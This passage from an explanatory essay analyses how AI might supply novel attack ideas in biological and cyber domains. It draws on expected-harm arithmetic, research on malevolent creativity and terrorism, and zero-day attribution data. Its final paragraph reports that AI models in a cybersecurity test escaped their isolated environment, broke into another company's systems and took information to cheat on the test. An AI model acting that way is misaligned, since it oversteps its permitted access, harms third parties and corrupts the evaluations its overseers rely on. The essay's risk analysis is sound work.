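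If preparation could also prevent 80% of the deaths from the new method, its expected toll would fall to 400 a year, well below that of the worst known method. This favours defences that work without anyone knowing the threat in advance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions two examples: reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses.

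The comparison also depends heavily on the yearly chance of a successful attack with a new method, which nobody can measure. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the expected toll would fall from 2,000 deaths to 20. Experience would hardly help to decide between the two figures, because even at one in 10,000 there is a 99% chance that a century would pass without such an attack (0.9999^100 ≈ 0.99). For the worst known method, at one in 1,000, the chance is still about 90%. Past attacks are therefore good evidence only about the first row of the table.

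A decision about one model should depend on how many expected deaths the model adds to each row. A model that tripled the chance of success with the worst known method would add 2,000 expected deaths a year, as many as one that doubled the chance with a new method. A developer with limited time could reasonably concentrate on known methods if it expected the model to help mainly with those. But developers have much better tests for that kind of help, so they risk treating the harm they can measure as the larger one.

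### What studies of crime and terrorism can show

Psychologists call originality used to harm others "malevolent creativity". In *Malevolent Creativity* (2008), Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley argued that people who want to hurt others can also be creative, and applied a model of creativity to terrorism and crime. In *Malevolent Creativity in Terrorist Organizations* (2013), Paul Gill and colleagues describe terrorist groups as both imitative and innovative. They observe that researchers have modelled how groups copy one another far more thoroughly than how they innovate, and offer a framework for studying the causes of innovation.

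GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, distinguishes between thinking of something new and the later stage of innovation, looking for a practical way to do it. It adds that, according to Gill and the terrorism scholar Brian Jenkins, the process may begin when a group asks whether it is satisfied. A group whose usual methods work would then have little reason to experiment, which fits the evidence from cybersecurity. Better defences against known methods could push such a group towards new ones.

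The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how powerful surprise can be and how quickly it can fade. Hijacking was an old crime, and crews and passengers had learned to expect demands and negotiations. Passengers on the fourth plane heard by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back. The plane crashed in a field, short of its target, less than 80 minutes after the first one had hit the World Trade Center. A new biological threat would probably keep its advantage for longer, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than changing how people respond to a hijacking.

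It is much harder to say whether original attacks succeed more often in general. *Measuring Tactical Innovation in Terrorist Attacks*, a study that tried to measure innovation across a large sample, notes how little data exist. Logan, Damadzic and colleagues, in *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks*, also used a large sample that researchers had coded for creativity, and examined how weapons and targets constrain innovation. But samples of attacks leave out the plans that groups abandoned, which can reverse the apparent result:

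| Invented example | Plans | Attacks carried out | Successes | Success rate per attack | Success rate per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 6% |
| Conventional | 100 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |

A researcher who had data only on the attacks would conclude that originality helps, even though a group choosing between plans would do five times better with a conventional one. Originality is also hard to judge in hindsight, because people rating an attack may see more ingenuity in it if they know it succeeded. Nearly all the evidence is about people, who can try far fewer ideas than a model can.

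### Who could use a new idea

Musheno compares each harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's skills, money, materials and staff to a ladder up to it. AI adds rungs to the ladder, but a new idea is one rung, so it helps only someone who has most of the others or can get them from the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. For new biological threats, the case that it mainly helps experts seems much stronger, because a novice would face the same practical obstacles as with a known agent and would also have no tested procedure to follow.

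The most worrying individual is probably a technically skilled person in a well-equipped laboratory, who has the materials and training and could recognise a good suggestion among many bad ones. Sandbrink thinks very few people have the motive, but one could be enough if the maximum possible harm were high.

States have the most resources, but they have often lacked a reason to use biological weapons. Sandbrink notes that the United States left the ones it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they did not keep well and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. New methods could matter more to a state than to a terrorist group if they made a weapon reliable enough for military planners to want it, though the threat of retaliation would remain.

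In cybersecurity, the groups that can use new flaws are already fairly varied. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. For the first time, Google's researchers attributed more of them to companies that sell surveillance tools and those companies' customers than to traditional state spying groups. They attributed nine to groups seeking money, up from five in 2024. A surveillance company's customer can buy an attack that it could not have devised itself, much as someone with an AI agent might get one by asking.

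AI may also reduce how much skill the user needs. Guru and colleagues found that attackers' technical sophistication correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of their risk scores, which included how much the model could help them. The researchers also saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using Claude inside networks they had already broken into, work that once took considerable experience.

An AI system could also act on its own idea. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown flaw, escaped from their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which Musheno summarises, they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. People had set the task, but no human attacker had to choose the target, recognise that the flaw was valuable or carry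 out the break-in. By contrast, a model with an idea for a biological weapon would still need a person or an automated laboratory to make the weapon.
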